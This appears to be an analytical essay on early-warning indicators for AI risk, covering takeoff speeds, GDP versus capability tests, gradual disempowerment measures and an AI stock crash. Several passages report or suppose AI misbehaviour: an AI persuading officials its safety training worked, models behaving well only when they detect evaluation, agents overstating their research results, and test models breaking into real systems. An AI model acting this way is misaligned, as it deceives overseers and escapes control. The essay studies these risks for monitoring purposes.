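Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks people will build very powerful AI some years before they build incredibly powerful AI. The first might raise economic growth to 50 percent a year, and the second to 100 percent or more. He also considers growth a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

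A slow takeoff might give less warning than its name suggests. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines that AI can do any work people do and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the economy develops like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
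| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth would complete the doubling, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. Growth would be clearly abnormal by the end of year 2, two years before the one-year doubling begins.

Planners would get less warning if AI output grew faster. Suppose it grew 7.5-fold a year, as the leading labs' combined revenue was doing in early 2026. Once AI produced 18 percent as much as people, total output would double within the next year. Growth from AI would be 2 percent two years before that point and 15 percent one year before, so planners would get about a year's notice at best.

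Ajeya Cotra also used growth in an earlier definition of transformative AI. She defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. That is about 30 percent a year, enough to double output every 2.6 years. Because this definition is conditional, a model could meet it on the day it finished training, before anyone had used it or GDP had changed. Cotra's definition therefore expresses capability in economic units, while Christiano's depends on growth that has actually happened.

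### The case that power spreads slowly

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to watch the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. For example, a model that could run an electricity grid has no power over one until a grid company connects it.

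They expect people to give AI that kind of power slowly. Researchers must first invent a method, then companies must build products with it, people must adopt them, and organisations must change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarises one of these limits by saying that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions so that its developers can learn from the failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

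Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes partly from about 50 systems that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most use decades-old statistical methods because institutions find newer ones hard to check. The institutions' caution seems justified in the case of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

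Benchmarks are misleading because they favour tasks that are easy to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the US bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a legal filing requires judgement and has no single correct result, so it is much harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

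They apply the same reasoning to loss of control. If someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones, so a badly designed system should fail while it can still do little harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Jeffrey Ding's research as historical support for focusing on diffusion. According to Ding, the countries that gained the most power in past technological revolutions were those that spread a technology widely through their economies, and they had not always invented it.

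This is a good argument for measuring how much people depend on AI, but a weaker one for ignoring capability tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't ignore them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their plan for an early warning system to detect when AI agents pass the capability thresholds needed for large real-world effects. They think passing a threshold is necessary for those effects but not always sufficient. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

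The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the most aggressive adopters will determine the pace, and that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institution's involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Both figures could be right if many doctors have tried chatbots but few rely on them.

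The more important part of the objection is that only three groups have to adopt AI before it becomes dangerous. The AI Futures Project lists them as the labs themselves, the government and the military. Labs have few rules to follow, know how to use their own models and can start at once. National adoption figures would barely change if all three groups came to depend on AI.

### A point of no return before growth

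Daniel Kokotajlo had already made a more general argument against relying on growth in 2020. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, says that planners should care most about the point of no return, the time after which people can do little to reduce AI risk. His reasoning has four steps:

1. If world growth accelerates in the next couple of decades, AI will almost certainly be the cause. Alternatives such as fusion power or space mining are unlikely to do it that soon.
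2. If AI causes a point of no return, that will also be an effect of its capabilities.
3. The two effects may require different capabilities, and may take different lengths of time to follow from them.
4. Anyone who uses growth as a warning therefore has to show that the required capabilities and the delays are similar, or that growth would come first.

If the capabilities that raise growth arrive at time *C*₁ and take *L*₁ years to do so, and those that cause a point of no return arrive at *C*₂ and take *L*₂ years, growth comes too late whenever

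*C*₂ + *L*₂ < *C*₁ + *L*₁

For example, AI that could raise growth might arrive in 2028 and take four years to spread, so growth would accelerate in 2032. AI that could cause a point of no return might arrive in 2030 and take only one year to do so. The point of no return would then come in 2031, a year before growth accelerated, even though the AI that could raise growth had arrived first.

Kokotajlo lists several ways this could happen:

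- **AI gains political or military power.** Advising a political faction might take fewer skills than speeding up the world economy. It could also be affordable much sooner, because AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them, while a faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser.
- **AI neutralises its opponents.** An AI with harmful goals wouldn't need to defeat an army if it could persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the remaining critics were paranoid.
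- **People misuse weaker AI.** A company or government that dismissed the risks could use AI to win the argument. Widespread AI persuasion could also make it much harder for society to agree on safety measures.
- **Governments keep AI off the market.** In a cold war, the best research might go to the state instead of to customers.
- **Someone causes a catastrophe.** Dozens of actors can already do enough damage to threaten humanity's survival, in his view, but none can accelerate world growth.
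- **AI speeds up research.** By the time the first useful inventions have spread through the economy, much more dangerous ones may exist.

These scenarios show that growth could come too late, but not how likely that is. Kokotajlo also accepts that the point of no return could coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

One objection is that there are many more ways to make money with AI than to cause a disaster, so some growth should come first. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate 30 percent of human tasks to accelerate growth, and that those tasks could easily include enough to make at least one disaster possible. He also reports Christiano's reply that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products, so the economy will speed up months or years before much better models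 exist.

The evidence so far is against Christiano on this point. Companies release products quickly, but most firms with AI still use it lightly, and national productivity has barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI spreads slowly outside a few industries. But slow diffusion lengthens *L*₁, so growth gives a later warning of any harm that doesn't depend on diffusion. Even if the two sides agree on how slowly firms adopt AI, they can still disagree about danger, because they disagree about whether AI has to spread widely before it can do great harm.

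Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI companies would be a significantly better indicator than GDP. In one of his scenarios, weaker AI systems are already very profitable and have alarmed everyone before the point of no return, but GDP growth hasn't risen because factories and robots take years to build. The labs' rapid revenue growth since 2023 is consistent with both the start of that scenario and an ordinary successful technology, so it can't settle the dispute.

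### Conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth only picked up strongly around 1850. If the rest of the world had waited for a jump in world output before resisting, it would have been at least a century late. Individual conquests could also be quick, such as Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico, which took two years.

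A reader disputed the economic half of this example in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 4,000-fold over the 6,000 years before AD 1000, but rough estimates suggest it grew something like 50-fold. Growth had therefore already accelerated in parts of Europe long before 1700. The reader compared this to an American economy that doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, with events becoming clearly strange during the second doubling.

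Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supports him less than he had thought. He still held that the point of no return had passed by 1700, when he thinks an observer would first have noticed the faster growth.

Even on the reader's figures, economic growth would have been a poor warning for the people Europeans conquered. In 1519, the Aztecs would have learned little from Spanish economic statistics and much more from seeing Spanish ships and weapons. But ships and weapons are closer to deployed power than to a test result, so the example doesn't show that benchmarks would have worked either. How people conquered other people may also be a poor guide to what AI systems would do.

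### Industries that AI can't easily speed up

National growth could also stay low for reasons unrelated to how capable AI is. The economist Eli Dourado made this case in 2023. Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, goes through four large parts of the US economy and finds that the main obstacles are political or legal:

- **Housing:** local rules on land use limit building, and the internet hasn't stopped estate agents from taking nearly 6 percent of the price of most homes.
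- **Energy:** new power plants and transmission lines face years of permits, opposition and lawsuits.
- **Transport:** the law has banned supersonic flight over the US for 50 years, and the government opposed removing even one crew member from freight trains.
- **Health:** the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of how the industry works.

He expects AI to disrupt the media industry, which needs few permits but makes up only about 2 percent of world output. If AI doubled the industry's output, the result would be a one-time rise in world GDP of about 2 percent.

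Dourado's essay is about productivity and doesn't discuss catastrophic risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, describes a possible scenario in which one such obstacle, regulation, keeps AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around it. Growth would then stay normal for years, and people couldn't use it to tell how close that point was.

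For AI to become dangerous before it has a large economic impact, labs would have to keep improving it without a boom in the rest of the economy, which seems possible. Their combined revenue is still tiny next to world output, but it already helps pay for much larger training runs. Neither the revenue nor the training depends on how quickly builders can finish houses or regulators can approve drugs.

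A reply in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* is that the chip industry could raise growth by itself. It would become the main driver of faster growth around 2040 if it grew by 30 percent a year, or around 2030 if it grew by 100 percent. Hyperscaler capex, much of which pays for chips, has been growing by 70 percent a year, so Dourado may be too pessimistic about total growth. But growth figures would mostly repeat what capex had already shown about such a boom, and they would miss part of it because of the gaps in national accounts.

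### Evidence from 2026

Several results from late 2026 show dangerous abilities appearing before any economic effect. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery valid and says it affects algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

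The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that newer US standards are unaffected. They are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. The models had earned nothing because they had no customers. OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, which would have suggested that progress had stalled. No public benchmark had revealed the ability either, and the companies found it in their own tests.

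Four days earlier, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted weakness, without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, and OpenAI earns about that much in a tenth of a second. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

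But the GPT-6.2 models were reportedly poorly received in the market. A model can disappoint customers and still be much better at breaking into computers, because customers pay for other abilities.

The test overstates the danger to a well-defended company. The simulated network had no defenders who could respond, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise these differences between tests and the real world.

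Evidence from real networks is mixed. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, a surge that the security firm VulnCheck mostly attributes to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, so if the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to about 1,400.

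Diffusion is slow for defenders too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of flaws found by Anthropic's AI. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the combined total had a recorded fix, although some repairs may be missing from the list.

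Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while a company is developing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four small exceptions, none of which involved a customer or a product. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

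Tests of AI systems on AI research point the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' reports overstated what they had done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents investigate two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

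Google DeepMind found a similar gap in its own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's AI progress had not sped up significantly. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile without the data behind them.

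These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about easy benchmarks, since models that write code very well still did poor research, but they don't support using economic impact instead. Epoch AI's experiment was a capability test, and a more realistic one than most. The share of code that AI writes measures adoption, and at Google DeepMind it would have raised a false alarm. Revenue would have too, since the leading labs' sales had grown several-fold over the previous year while their models remained bad at inventing training methods.

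### Which measure warns first

The best early warning depends on how the harm would come about.

| Route to harm | Earliest useful warning | Most useful economic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests of specific skills, such as hacking | Cost of a successful attack |
| AI-driven AI research | Realistic research tests and data from inside labs | Capex, as a sign of available computing power |
| Takeover by AI | Tests of capability and behaviour, and small incidents | AI use in labs, governments and armed forces |
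| Slow loss of influence | Adoption and delegation | The same measures |

**Misuse.** Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that slow diffusion doesn't protect people from misuse. Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) says that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They think the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They also estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so when a test finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders may have only those months to prepare. For biological weapons, a test can exaggerate the danger, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

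The cost of an attack is a useful economic number because it shows how many people could afford one. A cost of $168 would stop very few people. Such attacks would show up in GDP and revenue only after they had happened, if at all.

The earliest evidence of AI-driven AI research is inside the lab, but the share of code written by AI is too easy to misread. A more informative measure would be how much faster models improve than growth in computing power and human effort can explain, together with results from tests like Epoch AI's. Capital spending can rule out some scenarios by showing that a lab lacks the chips for them, but it can't show that AI has started to do good research.

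**Takeover.** Capability tests come first here too, but they could become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Planners should therefore also track incidents in which AI gains access nobody meant to give it, and how much access labs, governments and armed forces deliberately give it. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. Those contracts are tiny next to US GDP, but for takeover risk, who uses AI matters more than how many people use it.

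The case for using economic measures is strongest for a slow loss of human influence, because this harm would consist of people and institutions gradually handing work and decisions to AI. A capability test can show that a model could do a judge's or a manager's job, but not how many courts or companies have let it. Adoption would therefore be an early sign of this harm, even though it comes well after the capability itself. GDP would still be a poor guide, since people could hand over important decisions without producing much more.

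## Do adoption and delegation measure the gradual loss of human control?

In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in many small steps, and people lose influence without any system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI never improves suddenly and each AI system does roughly what its owner asks.

### Why institutions serve people

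Economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want, according to Kulveit and colleagues, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. But these institutions also can't function without human work, and the paper considers this need the more important reason. AI could weaken it in three areas:

- **The economy.** Companies pay workers because they need them, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP. If AI does most of the work, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what people need.
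- **Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI can write, select and pass on material by itself, which removes that limit.
- **The state.** Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, which restrains even dictators. A government with automated security forces and income from AI companies would need its citizens much less.

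Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Saudi Arabia and Oman illustrate the argument better than poor countries would, because their citizens can be fairly well off and still have little say in how they are governed. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment, and they expect strong economic growth to hide it. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

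According to the paper, people who notice the process and try to stop it would be at a competitive disadvantage, because a company that keeps close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the government for that income while it stops depending on them.

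If this argument is right, each step in adoption would be a small part of the harm itself rather than a late sign of it. A court that lets AI decide its cases has already taken influence away from judges. But a company that uses AI to tidy its emails has replaced nobody, and both would answer yes in surveys of business adoption. The argument is about whether institutions still need people, which those surveys don't measure.

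### Switching AI off for a week

One way to separate use from dependence is to ask what would happen if an organisation had to work without AI for a week. Imagine two government offices that decide claims for disability benefits:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Drafts letters | Decides claims |
| Caseworkers | 100 | 20 |
| Claims decided per week with AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
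| Claims decided per week without AI | 900 | 150 |
| Output lost | 10% | 85% |
| Time to recover fully without AI | Weeks | A year or more |

Both offices use AI every day and might pay the same amount for it. If the AI became unavailable, Office A would barely be affected, but Office B would stop paying most new claimants and would have to hire and train people before it could work without AI.

The test has to cover all AI suppliers at once, because otherwise an office could appear independent by switching to a rival model. An office can also depend on something without losing control to it. Both offices would stop without electricity, but electricity doesn't decide who gets a benefit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it says that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

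Some companies seem to be moving from using AI towards depending on it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires at Anthropic itself. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that employers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace. Cutting junior hiring does a company little harm at first, because its experienced staff are still there, but years later fewer people know how to do the work without AI.

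### Tasks handed over and tasks shared

The best-known data on delegation come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, a method described in Anthropic (2026). A conversation counts as automation if the user gives Claude a whole task, such as "translate this document", and then adds little further input or only asks for adjustments to the result. It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or asks it for feedback.

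In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use through its API as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on the Claude.ai website. By the January 2026 edition, augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on the website, while most API use was still automation.

The main text of the latest edition, from June 2026, doesn't update this overall split. Instead, Anthropic (2026) rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the company's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated the same kinds of task more fully in Claude Code. For example, the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth to produce a blog post or article, while the median Claude Code session took one human prompt.

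The gap shrank only to 0.26 points when Anthropic compared sessions that used its Sonnet models, so the product seems to matter more than the model. Delegation can therefore rise because people change tools, even if their behaviour within each tool stays the same. If automation stayed at 50 percent on the website and 77 percent in the API, but the API grew from 20 to 60 percent of all use, overall automation would rise from 55 to 66 percent. A planner who followed only the website would have seen delegation fall slightly in the winter of 2025–26, while the use of coding agents was starting to grow quickly.

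These categories also leave out what happens after the conversation. A translator who asks for a draft and then checks every line counts as automating, while a manager who discusses every decision with Claude and always takes its advice may count as augmenting. The second case matters because, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) explains, people who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, even if their joint output with the AI reflects values they would not have chosen. Human influence could then decline even while people still take part in every task.

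### Work that nobody reviews

Data on how AI's work is reviewed come closer to measuring human control than adoption and delegation do. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of these, 47 percent worked at organisations that rely on AI agents to review code the agents wrote. Only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI's changes as thoroughly as human ones. People at organisations that rely on AI review may still read some of the code, so 47 percent isn't the share of code that no person checks. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies worry about how AI-written code is checked.

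Agents' output can quickly grow beyond what people can review. Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. An employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes to review each hour of agent work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If that output grew fivefold, as software engineers' code commits did in six months, reading a week's worth would take two and a half weeks, so at least 60 percent would go unread.

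But agents at Anthropic spent 80 percent of session time waiting for a person to respond. This suggests that people still direct the work, but it also shows how much agent time a company could gain by letting agents continue without them. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If idle agents cost little, companies have less reason to skip review. A fall in waiting time would also be ambiguous, since people might be reviewing faster or might have stopped reviewing.

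Elsewhere, human checks still seem to limit what AI achieves. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software the firms released. The share of code written by AI therefore overstates how much people have handed over to AI.

The length of time an agent runs unattended is easy to record but is a poor measure of what is at stake. One agent might spend eight hours testing a program on an isolated computer, while another refuses someone a loan in one second. METR's time horizon is based on how long a task would take a person, so it measures neither the stakes nor the time an agent runs unattended.

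Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much money AI spends without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI. These would be better indicators because they give more weight to important decisions. But companies would have to agree on what counts as supervision. Under a loose definition, a manager who approves 500 payments with one click would be supervising them.

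### Workers' share of income

Labor's share of income is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.7 percent for US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. The previous low was 52.8 percent in the second quarter, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Workers' share of national income, a broader measure, has also fallen. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

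This measure is closest to the economic part of the argument, since it shows how much companies pay for human work. But it can fall for many reasons:

growth in labor's share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − growth in output per hour

Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 4.2 percent, consumer prices about 3.5 percent and output per hour 2.4 percent. The formula gives a fall of about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percentage points. This is a rough estimate because the formula should use the prices businesses charge, not consumer prices. The formula also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since pay can fall behind when workers have less bargaining power, inflation is unexpectedly high or a few companies become very profitable.

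There is little sign that AI has caused much of the recent decline. An analysis by Anthropic economist Peter McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more in jobs where people use Claude to automate many tasks than in other jobs (reported in Fortune, 2026). Unemployment in those jobs could miss young people whom companies never hired. Still, Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI GDP was less than 1 percent of US output in 2025, so AI would have needed to save employers far more than it earned to move the national figure by several points.

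Labor's share of income also doesn't measure who makes decisions. An official who signs whatever AI recommends earns the same salary as one who thinks about every case. Rising wages could even be falsely reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything.

### AI in government decisions

For the state, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, as well as how complex laws become. Counting the agencies that use AI would not be enough to measure the loss of human control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections continue and people formally make every decision, but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend.

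A better measure is how often officials overrule the AI, but that number is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose officials accept 998 of 1,000 recommendations. Either the AI is very good or the officials have stopped checking. An auditor could find out which by inserting 50 clearly wrong recommendations. If the officials catch 45, they are checking the AI's work, but if they catch only five, the AI is in effect deciding. Governments don't routinely publish results like these, and secrecy makes armed forces the least likely to do so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military use, subtle losses of control may go unnoticed until people have already given up authority.

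### Objections and replies

**People can delegate and stay in control.** Shareholders delegate to managers, and ministers to civil servants, without becoming powerless. Anthropic's June data give some support to this view. Claude produced more in conversations about tasks from highly paid occupations than in those about tasks from poorly paid ones, but users also took part more, with about one and a half times as many turns.

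Humans could gradually lose control even if individual users keep control of their AI. Every company owner could have perfect control over AI and use it to replace workers. The workers would then lose their bargaining power, and the government would lose the taxes they paid. Measures of oversight inside companies can't detect these losses, so planners also need to watch labor's share of income and the sources of government revenue.

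**Labor's share of income fell before AI.** It was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the 20th century and well below that by the early 2010s, a decade before ChatGPT. A record low in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about AI. A lower share could weaken workers' political power whatever its cause, because a government that gets less of its income from workers needs them less. This link must be loose, at least over this range, because Americans did not lose the vote as labor's share fell. Norway, an established democracy when it found oil, has also remained one. A faster decline in industries that use AI heavily than in the rest would be useful evidence of AI's effect.

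**AI companies supply the data.** Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays similar doubts from researchers about Anthropic's staff study, which appeared shortly before the company's planned share sale. The sample for Anthropic's user survey was also unusual, with about 30 percent of respondents working in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers. Respondents who delegated most reported learning as much as anyone else, but Anthropic concedes that this doesn't rule out a loss of skills.

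The company gains from showing that agents do a lot of work, but loses if the public concludes that nobody is supervising them. Its figures are probably more reliable for trends within one product than for the economy as a whole. Customers and auditors could avoid relying on these figures by running switch-off tests and planting errors, neither of which requires a lab's logs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but new technologies have usually provoked conflict, regulation and organised resistance. Jedlička thinks that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause a sudden social break before the technology arrives.

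This is a good reason not to extend today's adoption trends for decades, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI might reduce that need. Resistance should therefore be most effective early, when people still do most of the work.

### What would be alarming, and whether it would come in time

Kulveit and colleagues leave open at what point the loss of influence becomes critical, so any threshold is a judgement. No single measure described here would justify an alarm, because each has harmless explanations. A combination would be much harder to explain away:

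- Several essential services, such as courts, benefits or payments, could not run for a week without AI and would need more than a year to recover.
- The officials responsible for them miss most planted errors.
- Labor's share falls by several points within a few years, fastest in industries that use AI most, and taxes on wages shrink as a share of government revenue.

The first two could give a warning while people can still reverse course. Suppose Office B wants 100 caseworkers again and each experienced caseworker can train two new ones a year, so the number triples annually. Recovery would take about a year and a half starting from 20 caseworkers, two and three-quarter years from five, and just over four years from one. The recovery time grows slowly as caseworkers leave, but it can't be estimated once the last one goes, because nobody is left to teach. An office that tests itself every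 year should notice the loss well before then. However, offices can't recruit from each other if every office in the country has made the same cuts.

Labor's share of income would probably shift too late to be a useful trigger. By the time the national figure had moved far enough to rule out ordinary causes, many organisations would have reorganised, and workers would have less power to demand a change. For this reason, *Position* argues for passing a token tax in advance, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

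Current measurements are not alarming for society as a whole. McCrory found no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and even Anthropic's agents spend most of their time waiting for people. So now is a good time to start switch-off tests, because most organisations could still fail one without serious harm and would learn which skills they need to keep.

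## Should an AI investment crash lower estimates of catastrophic risk?

AI revenue, adoption and capital spending have mostly risen since 2023, so people who design triggers tend to plan for increases. But AI companies' share prices fell in the autumn of 2026. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value between 6 October and 20 November. If prices keep falling and investors stop funding new data centers, many people will conclude that the warnings about AI were wrong too.

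A crash could change a reasonable estimate of the risk by revealing something about AI or by changing what happens to AI afterwards. If investors sell because the labs' new models have stopped improving, the crash is evidence of a stall that would have happened even if share prices had stayed high. If they sell because interest rates have risen, the crash is not evidence about the models, but it could still slow AI progress by making data centers more expensive to finance.

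### What a crash would reveal

Bayes' rule shows how far a crash should move someone's beliefs. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a planner who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI capability is stalling. The planner also thinks that a crash is 60 percent likely if capability is stalling and 20 percent likely if it isn't. After a crash, the probability of a stall is

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

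In 100 such situations, AI would be stalling in 30, and a crash would occur in 18 of those and in 14 of the other 70. So 18 of the 32 crashes, or about 56 percent, would come with a stall. A planner who initially put the chance of a stall at 10 percent, perhaps because recent models had done well in tests, would raise it to only 25 percent after a crash.

The result depends on how often crashes happen for other reasons. Suppose there is also a 40 percent chance that interest rates or bad debts cause a crash, whether or not AI capability is stalling. A crash is then more likely in both cases, so it is weaker evidence of a stall. The last column of the table assumes that the risk of catastrophe over ten years is 5 percent if capability is stalling and 20 percent if it isn't, which gives an overall risk of 15.5 percent before any crash.

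| Causes of a crash | Chance of a crash if stalling | Chance of a crash if not | Probability of a stall after a crash | Estimated risk after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 60% | 20% | 56% | 11.6% |
| The same, plus a 40% chance of a crash from rates or debt | 76% | 52% | 39% | 14.2% |
| Rates or debt only | 40% | 40% | 30% | 15.5% |

A rise in interest rates can sharply reduce the value of AI companies because their expected profits lie far in the future. A promise of $100 in 20 years is worth $21.50 today if investors want a return of 8 percent a year, but $17.80 if they want 9 percent. The extra percentage point reduces the value by about 17 percent, even though expected profits have not changed.

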